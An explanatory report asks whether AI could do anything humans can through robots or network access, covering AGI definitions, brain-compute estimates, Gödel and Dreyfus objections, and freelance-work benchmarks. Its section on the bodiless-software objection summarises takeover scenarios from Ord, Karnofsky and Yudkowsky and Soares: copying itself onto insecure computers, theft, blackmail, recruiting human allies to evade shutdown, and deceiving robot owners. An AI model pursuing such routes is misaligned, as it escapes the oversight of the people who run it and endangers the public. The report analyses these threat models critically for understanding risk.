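# Whether AI could do anything a human can, through a robot body or an internet connection

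## The claim, its parts and how it can be tested

Most artificial intelligence (AI) today is software that runs in data centres and interacts with the world through a network connection. It is usually built around a language model, a neural network that engineers train to predict text and that can then answer questions, write programs and hold conversations. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a program or a robot. Some writers on the dangers of AI claim that such systems could eventually do anything humans can, using robots for physical tasks and the internet to act at a distance. The online explainer *What could a superintelligent AI do* makes the broadest version of this claim, that a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any person) could do whatever we can imagine humanity doing, with only the laws of physics as a hard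 limit.

The claim has three parts, and any of them could fail while the others hold. The AI must have a capable mind. For physical tasks, it must also have a body, and *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) defines an embodied agent as one whose physical body allows both sensing and motor control. For tasks at a distance, it must have a connection that gives it remote influence, meaning the ability to affect people, machines or institutions through a network without a body present.

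Research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks, mostly concerns the mind alone. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind and not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this wording seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. The objection is fair, and a company could announce AGI under either definition without having a machine that can climb stairs.

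Some AI researchers dispute that mind and body can be separated this cleanly, because they hold that an artificial agent needs a body of some kind before it can develop intelligence at all. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) reports that view and rejects it as too centred on humans, while granting that nobody can understand human intelligence without considering the body. This report separates mind and body only to help identify whether a task failed because of the planning or the gripper.

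### Four readings

"AI could do anything a human can" might mean any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest.

1. Some possible machine could do it. This reading sets no date and does not require that anyone will ever build the machine. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues for it from the premise that the brain is a biological computer.
2. A machine with a body that people could build could do it. Now motors, batteries and artificial skin matter. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "Physical AGI" for a system that solves unfamiliar real-world problems across many domains about as well as capable humans, and acts reliably while doing so. It treats this as the ultimate goal of a line of research, with the work still ahead.
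3. A system that uses the robots and networks already in the world could do it. The mind may be better than any now running, but it gets no new hardware to start with.
4. Today's systems can do it.

Proving a claim on this list also proves every claim above it, but not those below it. If a robot mangles an orange in 2026, that is evidence about today's systems and almost no evidence about possible machines. Likewise, a proof that brains are computers would not show that any existing robot can peel an orange. Much of the argument about AI goes wrong because one side defends what a machine could do in principle while the other attacks the products now on sale.

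Any assessment of today's systems also needs a date. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large international group of experts, judged that AI agents consistently failed at longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. It also noted that the length of tasks agents could handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, a list of failures can be out of date within a year.

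### One person or everybody, once or every time

"A human" is ambiguous too. No single person can transplant a liver, tune a piano and interpret between Finnish and Korean, though some people can do each. *A Definition of AGI* uses one well-educated individual as its standard, and explicitly not the combined knowledge and skill of all such people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale that begins with mastery of a single specialty, such as one game, and ends with the "entire suite of human cognitive tasks", which no individual has mastered. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* doubts that a single "human level" exists, since people differ enormously at each kind of mental work and AI may have a very different profile of strengths.

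Some tasks, such as running a railway or making computer chips, require an organised group. An AI could match any one engineer at a chip factory and still be unable to do what the whole factory does. The widest form of the claim covers what humanity can do, including the work of such groups.

The other ambiguity concerns "do". A robot that replaces a tap washer once, on film, has shown that the thing is possible with that robot and that tap. A plumber's customers expect more, and the gap is larger than it looks, because errors compound. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps, the machine gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps fail independently and nothing gets a second try. The whole job then succeeds with probability

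$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

and at 99% per step the figure is still only about 0.82. Human workers escape this arithmetic mostly by noticing a mistake and doing the step again, so the ability to recover from an error can matter more than the rate of errors. Reliability, here, means how often a system completes a task correctly over many attempts.

The claim also involves speed and cost. A machine that did everything a person does at a thousand times the wage would satisfy it in one sense but change very little. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers several times, asked them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That standard is very demanding because it includes price and compares the machine with people who do each job for a living. In its own discussion of "human-level" AI, the group leaves open whether the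 system must have been built, and in what quantity or at what price it must be available.

### What an interface has to supply

An interface is the means by which an AI system senses the world and acts on it. It can be a network connection, a robot, or a person who follows instructions. Any interface must provide enough sensing, force, speed of response, access and permission for the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes access from permission. Access is the channels and resources through which a system can affect the world, such as internet connectivity or cloud computing. Permissions are its authorisations to take specific actions, such as running code or making a payment.

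To fix a leaking tap, someone has to shut off the water, take off the handle, undo a nut that may not have moved in fifteen years, replace the worn washer, put the tap back together and check for drips.

A robot under the AI's control would have to supply all of this itself. It needs to see under the sink and feel whether a thread has crossed. It has to apply enough torque to free the nut without cracking the basin, and react within a fraction of a second when the spanner slips. It also has to be in the house, with the owner's consent. A robot can appear to meet these demands by itself when a person is controlling it remotely, which is called teleoperation. A film of a teleoperated repair is good evidence of what the robot's hands can do, but it provides no evidence about the AI's ability to control them.

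An AI agent could instead hire a plumber by finding one online, describing the fault, agreeing a time and paying. The plumber is then part of the AI's interface and supplies the training, touch, strength, reflexes and van, so the AI only has to send messages and transfer money. The hard part becomes getting permission, because the agent needs an account it may spend from and somebody must let the plumber in.

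Or the householder could hold up a phone on a video call while the AI talks them through the job. The AI can see and hear, but it has to ask about everything else ("is it stiff, or is it stuck?"), and the householder does the physical work. A two-second delay between question and answer is a serious problem with a burst pipe, though it hardly matters with a dripping tap.

The tap stops leaking in all three cases. But if hiring the plumber counts as the AI doing the job, the universal claim becomes too easy to satisfy, because anything with money and an email address can "do" whatever people will do for pay. The survey definition from AI Impacts rules this out with the word "unaided". For questions about power or danger, hiring the plumber does count, since the result is the same whoever does the repair, but only while plumbers are willing to come. It therefore helps to record what the AI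 did and what others supplied in each case.

AI can act on physical equipment through a network connection alone, since many motors and valves already take commands from computers. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research organisation for the safety of physical AI, therefore overstate the limits when they write that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands". Operators run particle accelerators from a control room, for example, and *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (2026) sets out a five-level scale for handing that work to software. At the top level, which no facility has reached, routine operation needs no human operator. Even that level excludes physical repair and other work on site, and when something breaks, the system should put itself into a safe state and call an expert.

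An AI could have everything else a task requires and still not be permitted to do it. A machine might one day weigh evidence as well as any juror, but no court would seat it. The surveys exclude such tasks. AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore tasks where being human is intrinsically an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, which put a similar question to the American public, excluded tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans". The exclusion is reasonable in a forecast of technology, but it implies that the universal claim, taken literally, is false under present law.

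### The objection that software has no body

Much of the claim's prominence comes from an argument about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. People who warn that AI might overpower humanity often hear that a program on a server has no hands, so it cannot hurt anyone, and that someone can switch it off as a last resort. *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* (The Conversation, 2023) makes a milder version of this objection. It accepts that AI could in theory kill large numbers of people but says this depends largely on humans deciding to give it executive control.

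The philosopher Toby Ord replied to the blunt version in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage that the magazine Nautilus reprinted. He calls it a "major misconception" that seizing control requires robots. An AI without robots can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord thinks these are exactly what it needs. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to get millions of others to win physical contests for them, not by personal strength. In the path Ord sketches, an AI system hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, steals money through them, and uses the money, along with blackmail and propaganda, to acquire human helpers. He notes that human criminals have already done each of these things over the internet, but that no AI system of 2020 could do any of them.

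The dictators show that a leader does not need physical strength. They are weaker evidence that words from any source would be enough, because each dictator also had armed followers and years to gather them. An AI would need substitutes for both the followers and the time, and in Ord's sketch it relies largely on stolen money.

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, answered the question "How can AIs be dangerous without bodies?" in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He assumes a less intelligent AI than Ord does. It has no body and is roughly as able as a person, so it can do "anything a human working remotely from a computer could do". He argues that it is dangerous because it runs in enormous numbers and the copies coordinate, which he assumes for the sake of argument. Together they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military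 equipment from a distance, and earn money through research and trading. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we would worry about those humans, so we should worry about the AIs.

Karnofsky grants that the power to switch off servers would hinder the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to get around it, for instance by having human allies rent property and servers in their own names. He rightly calls his account of how this might happen "necessarily speculative". The comparison with another planet is persuasive if one accepts both his numbers and the assumption that the AIs would coordinate, but it has little force for a single system that its operators are watching.

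Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, address the objection that a digital AI could not affect people in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* They argue that an AI that can talk to users can pay, blackmail, trick or ask them for help, much as crime bosses have run their empires from prison. An AI with direct use of the internet can also do whatever a remote worker or a hacker could. They point to two early signs of AI's influence on people. Many users demanded GPT-4o back when OpenAI withdrew it, and a language model once caused hundreds of people to show up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

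These incidents show that a program can move a crowd by accident. Neither incident shows whether a program can get particular people to do a particular thing, in order and on time, which is harder.

Yudkowsky and Soares are also the ones who discuss robots. They believe that software limits present robots more than hardware does, so a sufficiently smart AI could take control of existing machines by hacking them or deceiving their owners. Experiments can test this claim because it concerns equipment that already exists. They also think an AI may not need robots, since a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough. Yudkowsky had earlier sketched a version of this route that used proteins ordered by mail. They answer the milder objection, that humans must first hand over control, by saying that humans will do so. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* observes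 that an AI sealed under a dozen metres of concrete would be safe but useless, and people build these systems to use them.

### Every capability, or enough of them

None of these replies needs the universal claim. Let $H$ be the set of things humans can do and $A$ the set of things an AI can do through the interfaces it has. The universal claim is

$$H \subseteq A,$$

and a single task that belongs to $H$ and not to $A$ refutes it. The argument about catastrophe needs only that there is some set of capabilities $S$, sufficient for the catastrophe, with

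$$S \subseteq A.$$

A counterexample to the universal claim affects this second statement only if every sufficient set includes the missing task. If robots never learn to peel an orange, the universal claim is false, but the danger is unchanged unless every route to disaster requires that skill. $S$ can also include capabilities outside $H$. Karnofsky's argument relies most on one of these, the ability to run as a million copies of oneself.

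There is no agreed list of what belongs in $S$. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers a partial one for loss of control, which it defines as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The list includes planning and acting autonomously, deception, persuasion, evading oversight, and making copies of oneself. Nothing on the list requires handling physical objects. According to the report, experts disagree about which combination of capabilities would be needed and at what level, and capability alone would not be enough. The system would also need a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity.

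An AI that ended humanity and meant to keep running afterwards would need someone or something to repair the power stations. Every set of abilities sufficient for that kind of catastrophe therefore probably includes a large amount of physical work, so robots' failures at housework are relevant to whether an AI could cause it.

Each of the nine practical cases below emphasizes a different interface, ranging from freelance jobs received and delivered as files to kitchen work, where both the materials and the results are physical. The cases include tasks at which AI seems weak as well as those at which it seems strong, because a single task that a human can do and AI can't would disprove the claim.

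## The argument that a computer can do whatever a brain can

Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024. As a student at the University of Toronto, he helped to build AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than its rivals (Kalvapalle, 2025). When the university gave him an honorary doctorate on 6 June 2025, he said in his speech that AI will one day do all the things that people can do, "Not just some of them, but all of them" (Shimabukuro, 2025). He reasoned that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to do the same things.

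Sutskever added that AI could do anything a person can learn, and guessed that this would take three, five or perhaps ten years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*. His speech relied more on intuition than on technical detail, as the article notes, but philosophers and computer scientists have debated the argument behind his claim for decades. That argument has four premises.

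1. Everything a person does comes from physical processes in the brain and body, responding to what reaches the senses.
2. A computer program could reproduce the brain's share of this, giving the same kinds of output for the same inputs.
3. A computer that people can build would run that program fast enough.
4. Training could find the program, using data and computing power that people can obtain.

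If all four hold, people can build a machine that does the work of a brain. The weakest reading of the universal claim, that some possible machine could do it, requires no assumptions about speed or training. Those assumptions matter for actually having such a machine.

Few scientists dispute that what people do has physical causes. Someone who believes that an immaterial soul moves the body will reject the argument from the start, and experiments are unlikely to change their mind, though the effects of strokes, anaesthetics and alcohol suggest that thought depends on the brain's physical state. The argument's other premises need more support.

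### What a program can reproduce

Sutskever's statement that the brain *is* a computer is stronger than his argument requires. In The Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, the philosopher who wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025) accepts that scientists may use computational models to study the brain, but finds it problematic to claim that neural systems literally compute. Sutskever could concede this without weakening his argument, since programs forecast the weather even though nobody thinks the atmosphere is a computer. The brain acts on the world mainly by sending signals to muscles, and a computer can send signals to a motor, so a simulated brain could have physical effects that a simulated storm can't. The argument concerns only what such a program could do, not whether it would be conscious.

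People often support this premise with the Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in 1936. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a clerk could calculate by following fixed rules, given a pencil and unlimited paper and time. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and an ordinary computer with enough memory can do the same calculations. The thesis applies only to calculation by following rules, not to physical systems such as brains or storms, and it doesn't cover speed. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the thesis, corrects the many writers who took it to mean that a computer can simulate any physical system.

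The argument relies on a claim about physics, that a computer can simulate any physical process, including those in the brain. The physicist David Deutsch gave an exact version of this claim in 1985, but nobody has proved it. The evidence for it is that physicists have found no process in nature that a computer clearly could not simulate as closely as they liked, given enough time and memory. If a computer could not simulate the brain, the brain would be the first known exception.

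Closeness matters because voltages and chemical concentrations in the brain vary continuously, while digital computers work in steps. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing addressed this with the example of a continuous machine that might give a slightly different answer each time it is asked for the value of π. A digital computer could imitate it by picking at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart. Brains are noisy too, and the same stimulus rarely produces quite the same pattern of nerve impulses twice. No program will therefore predict what a particular person will say on a given day, but to match people's abilities it only has to do what some competent person might have done.

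### The objection from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and later the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds can do something no program can. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any system $F$ of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems a program could list. Gödel showed how to construct a statement $G_F$ that amounts to "$F$ does not prove this statement". If $F$ is consistent, it cannot prove $G_F$, so $G_F$ is true.

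Suppose somebody claims that a certain machine is equivalent to Lucas's mind. The mathematical statements the machine can produce are the theorems of some system $F$. The machine can't prove $G_F$, but Lucas can see that it is true, so his mind is not that machine. He can repeat this argument for every machine anyone proposes.

The trouble is in "can see". What Gödel's reasoning establishes is a conditional,

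$$\text{$F$ is consistent} \;\Rightarrow\; G_F,$$

and $F$ can prove that conditional as well. To do better than the machine, Lucas has to know that $F$ is consistent, and with a system complicated enough to reproduce a mathematician's abilities he would have no way of knowing. Gottlob Frege, one of the best logicians who ever lived, trusted his own axioms until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out a contradiction. Hilary Putnam gave this reply in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. It has become the standard one, and Penrose's more elaborate versions did not persuade most logicians that he had escaped it.

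People also contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems. A machine that reasoned as fallibly as a mathematician might escape the limit too. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

Michael Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows that thinking may be computation in some sense, but denies that it is the kind a Turing machine can carry out. That commits Penrose to physics that no ordinary computer can simulate. Known quantum mechanics does not qualify, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum system, though very slowly. Penrose therefore appeals to an undiscovered theory of quantum gravity, whose effects he places in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated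 in 2000 that the quantum states Penrose needs would break down there within about $10^{-13}$ seconds, some ten billion times faster than a neuron fires. Penrose's collaborator Stuart Hameroff and others dispute the assumptions behind that figure. Even if they are right, someone would still have to show that people need this process to cook or drive.

### How much computing a brain does

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, collected the estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He measured computing power in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs each second. One of his methods starts from the brain's parts. The brain has between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and an average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten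 seconds and once a second. That makes $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals through synapses per second. If imitating each signal takes between 1 and 100 operations, then the total is

$$10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{17} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

Carlsmith compared this with other approaches, such as scaling up from the computation needed to imitate the retina, and with the limit that thermodynamics sets on a brain running on 20 watts. He concluded that, with the right software, $10^{15}$ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He put the chance that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

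Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, has a peak speed of about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training AI. The comparison is then

$$\frac{10^{15}}{2.25 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.44 \text{ chips}, \qquad \frac{10^{21}}{2.25 \times 10^{15}} \approx 440{,}000 \text{ chips}.$$

On Carlsmith's central estimate, half a chip is enough to match the brain. On the pessimistic estimate, it would take 440,000 chips. At a kilowatt each, they would draw 440 megawatts, the output of a mid-sized power station, whereas the brain uses less power than many light bulbs.

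Speed is only one requirement, as Carlsmith pointed out. A program that stored one byte for each synapse would need 100 to 1,000 terabytes of memory. A B200 chip holds roughly 0.18 terabytes, so storing that much would take about 550 to 5,500 chips. Nobody knows whether a program as capable as a brain needs a number for every synapse.

These figures are also for matching what the brain does, and copying a brain in detail would take more computation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), estimate around $10^{18}$ FLOP/s to simulate neurons that either fire or stay quiet, and $10^{22}$ to model the electrical behaviour of each cell. The premise about speed looks safe if Carlsmith is right about the computation needed to match what the brain does, but it could still fail for any one machine of practical size if the fine details turn out to matter.

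### Whether training could find the program

Even if the right program exists and a chip can run it, somebody still has to find it. Engineers try to find it by training a neural network, which means adjusting the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that this cannot produce a human-like mind in any realistic amount of time. They grant that thinking may be computation and that a suitable program exists, but they object when people conclude that because such a mind is possible in principle, it is inevitable and coming soon.

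They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations paired with human behaviour, the data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, such that

$$p_A \ge g + \epsilon(n).$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that the program, put in a randomly drawn situation, does something a person might do there, and $n$ is the maximum length, in bits, of a description of the situation. The probability of choosing such a behaviour by random guessing is $g$. If 1,000 behaviours are possible and a person might show 10 of them, $g$ is 0.01. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin $\epsilon(n)$, which may shrink as situations grow more complex, though not too quickly. Ingenia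 doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

The theorem is that this task is intractable, meaning no method can do it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. For example, a method whose number of steps doubles with each extra bit needs about $10^{30}$ steps at 100 bits, which would take a B200 about eighteen million years at one step per operation.

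The proof uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The solver gets examples of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and must tell whether a short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples several times and test the resulting programs on fresh ones. If one of them beat a coin toss, she would know that the labels were predictable. She would then have solved the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have such a method.

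Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that behaves unlike a person in exponentially many situations. They extend the argument to whole capacities such as language and perception, and they deny that engineers could avoid the problem by building a mind piece by piece.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap. At the start of the proof, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but by the time the proof uses Hirahara's puzzle, $\mathcal{D}$ is any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof establishes that no learning method works on *every* such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in outline. Some of these distributions come from cryptographic functions, whose designers make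 the outputs look random. Human behaviour, by contrast, has a great deal of structure. For instance, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

Guerzhoy shows that something must be wrong with the proof by replacing "human-like mind" with "recognising the photographs in ImageNet", an image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so image recognition should also be intractable, yet Sutskever and his colleagues trained a network, AlexNet, to do it in 2012. The same kind of substitution would imply that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

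AlexNet succeeded partly because its design suited the way objects appear in photographs. Guerzhoy calls this kind of built-in advantage an inductive bias, and a repaired proof would have to show that no inductive bias suits human behaviour. Someone repairing the proof might try to use the fact that people can carry out very complicated procedures with pencil and paper. But the training data could include the intermediate steps as well as the answers, which may make the procedures much easier to learn.

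Guerzhoy argues convincingly in *Computational Brain & Behavior* (2026) that the theorem does not establish what its paper's abstract claims, but he says he hasn't proved the opposite. There may be no good head start for learning a human-like mind, or there may be one that nobody ever finds. The theorem is also about resembling people, while the universal claim is about getting things done, and a machine might cook a decent omelette by a method no cook would recognise.

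In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from natural history. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that speak. If no efficient process can produce such creatures, then either they appeared by an almost impossible fluke or P ≠ NP is false. P ≠ NP is the widely held assumption in computer science that some problems are much harder to solve than to check. He thinks doubting this assumption would be more reasonable than believing in the fluke.

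"Efficient" can still mean a very large amount of computation, though. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI, put the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past at about $10^{41}$ operations. A million B200s at full speed would need more than a trillion years for that. A child's learning takes far less. At Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, thirty years of life (about $10^9$ seconds) come to $10^{24}$ operations, which a thousand of these chips could perform in five days. So there is enough computing power for a method that learns as efficiently as a child, but nowhere near enough to repeat evolution. Existing methods need an amount somewhere in between, and they are helped by the enormous stock of text that people have written.

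Sutskever has since said, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's November 2025 episode *Ilya Sutskever*, that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they carry less of what they learn over to new situations. He called this gap very fundamental. His remark is consistent with his Toronto speech, because a better method may exist, but it makes the three-year end of his timescale look more optimistic.

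### Turing sets the body aside, and Dreyfus objects

Sutskever reasoned from the brain to "all the things that we can do", and many of those things need hands. Turing was more careful in his 1950 paper, where he proposed judging a machine by whether a questioner, exchanging typed messages with it and with a person, could tell which was which. He wrote that one advantage of this test was the fairly sharp line it drew between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise a machine for losing a beauty contest or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

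Turing also listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. He thought people believed this because they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each useful for only one purpose. He compared this to English children concluding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

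Turing answered several claims about what machines can't do. He argued that a machine could make mistakes, either because a part failed or because it drew a wrong conclusion from its evidence, and that one programmed to pass for human could make arithmetic errors on purpose. A machine could be the subject of its own thought in the sense that a program can examine and alter its own workings. To the claim that machines can't do anything new, he replied that they often surprised him. He granted that someone might make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but thought the attempt would be idiotic. He added that the inability to enjoy them might matter indirectly, by making it harder for a machine and a person to be friends.

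In most of these answers, Turing asks what the disability would look like in practice and then describes a machine without it. The answers barely address physical tasks, because he had already set those aside. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he imagined a machine with wheels, mechanical hands and cameras for eyes that roamed the countryside to educate itself, and remarked that it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He preferred to begin with a brain that had more or less no body, and with subjects such as chess, mathematics and code-breaking.

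Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, rejected this argument. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that intelligence grows out of having a body and using it to cope with the world. We understand chairs because we get tired and our knees bend. Someone who had never sat down could list the features of chairs and still not see why a tree stump could be a seat. *Mind over Machine* (1986), which he wrote with his brother Stuart, describes how a learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine, usually without noticing. In the book's account, experienced drivers can't reduce this skill to rules because they aren't following any.

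Dreyfus was largely right about the AI of his day, whose designers tried to write knowledge down as rules. But neural networks learn from examples, without anyone having to state the rules. In a new introduction published in 1992, he accepted that much of his original argument did not apply to them, and he focused instead on how they generalise. There are endless ways to extend a set of examples to a new case. He argued that a network would extend them as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a body that could move and be hurt in human ways.

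The AI researcher Douglas Lenat offered a counterexample in Madeleine J., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and unable to use her hands for most of her life, but she had become well read and articulate by listening to books. Dreyfus answered that she still had a body with an inside and an outside, felt hunger and had other people moving her about. Her case shows that a person can acquire a great deal of common sense without sight or working hands, but not how much a mind could acquire without a body.

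Language models are a better test because they have never had bodies, and their competence in conversation counts against the broad claim that understanding a situation requires one. It is weaker evidence about whether they can learn how a slipping spanner feels, since people rarely describe that in writing. Even if Dreyfus's argument is entirely correct, it gives engineers a reason to put AI in a robot and let it practise. The only requirement a robot couldn't meet is having human needs and injuries, and nobody has shown that changing a gear requires those.

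### What the argument leaves out

Even a perfect artificial brain would need something to control. A program that reproduced a violinist's brain would produce commands for that violinist's muscles and would need signals from the roughly 17,000 touch sensors in the skin of each hand. If it were connected to a two-fingered gripper instead, it would have to learn to play again from the beginning, and the gripper might not be capable of vibrato. Moravec's paradox, the observation that adult reasoning has been easier to automate than a toddler's movements, is a reason not to treat the body as a detail to add later.

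The argument also doesn't establish when AI will be able to do all this, or at what cost. Sutskever's estimate of three to ten years rests on his sense of how research is going, and all four premises could be true even if the work took a century. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one B200 costs about ten cents an hour. The 440,000 chips in Carlsmith's pessimistic case would use about $44,000 of electricity an hour, which is too much to pay for a routine job such as mending a tap.

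Some human acts would remain impossible for a machine, because being human is part of what the act is. Bearing a child is the clearest example. Emily Partridge and colleagues, in *An extra-uterine system to physiologically support the extreme premature lamb* (2017), kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid, and a later version of that equipment might one day bring a human baby to term. The baby would be as real as any other, but no woman would have carried it, and a couple who wanted a pregnancy as well as a child would not have had the pregnancy. By contrast, a change in the law could allow a machine to sit on a jury or sign a contract.

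Other cases are smaller. A machine might grow a kidney for a patient, but it can't donate one of its own, as a sister can. It could lead a support group for people with cancer, perhaps very well, but it couldn't truthfully tell them that it had had cancer too.

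## Doing paid work over the internet

Karnofsky's argument assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Freelance marketplaces offer a way to test that assumption, because customers there send files to someone they may never meet and get files back. An AI agent can take the freelancer's place without a body, and the customer can judge its work the same way they would judge a person's.

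The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) around this idea, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They discarded incomplete or unsuitable projects, added some from elsewhere, and ended up with 240 projects in 23 fields, including animation, architecture, music production, data analysis and translation. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much larger projects, up to 450 hours and $22,500, raised the averages to 29 hours and $633.

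### How the judges decide

Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the work that the professional delivered. The agent receives the brief and the files, along with a list of file formats that the judges can open and an instruction not to ask any questions. It then works alone until it hands in its own files. Three trained people compare these with the professional's work. Each decides whether the agent has satisfied the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept the result as the commissioned work. If the professional's version has small flaws, the judges forgive similar ones in the agent's. The majority decides, and the main score is

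$$\text{automation rate} = \frac{\text{projects on which the judges accept the agent's work}}{\text{all projects}}.$$

An agent gets no credit for nearly finishing.

In the first round, the judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of careful judging than it looks, because two people who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more useful. They re-examined all the work the judges had accepted, and two of them judged 50 randomly chosen projects again and found no wrongful rejections. But they calculated that, with a sample of 50, the true rate of wrongful rejections could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

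The 240 projects are not a fair sample of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to the client, such as tutoring, work that people do in teams, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as getting a website to rank higher in searches. Leaving out teamwork and long-running jobs probably raises the agents' scores. But the researchers also excluded most commercial writing because AI could already do much of it, and that lowers the scores.

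### A ring with a different stone

One of the published projects is a jewellery design. The client has an engagement ring with an emerald-cut stone, which is rectangular with trimmed corners, and wants to see the same ring with a marquise cut, a narrow oval that comes to a point at each end. The agent is given a reference photograph and a table of specifications, and has to return a 3D model of the new ring and photorealistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold.

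The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (July 2026) shows three agents' attempts at this brief alongside the professional's version. The best attempt came from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and was much better than anything earlier systems had produced. However, the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, had a simple rounded shape that the reviewers called low-effort, and they concluded that a client would not accept the ring as finished work. The project therefore counts as a failure, just as it would if the agent had submitted an empty file.

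Another project required a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was a misshapen block without textures, and nobody could have used it to fit out a bathroom.

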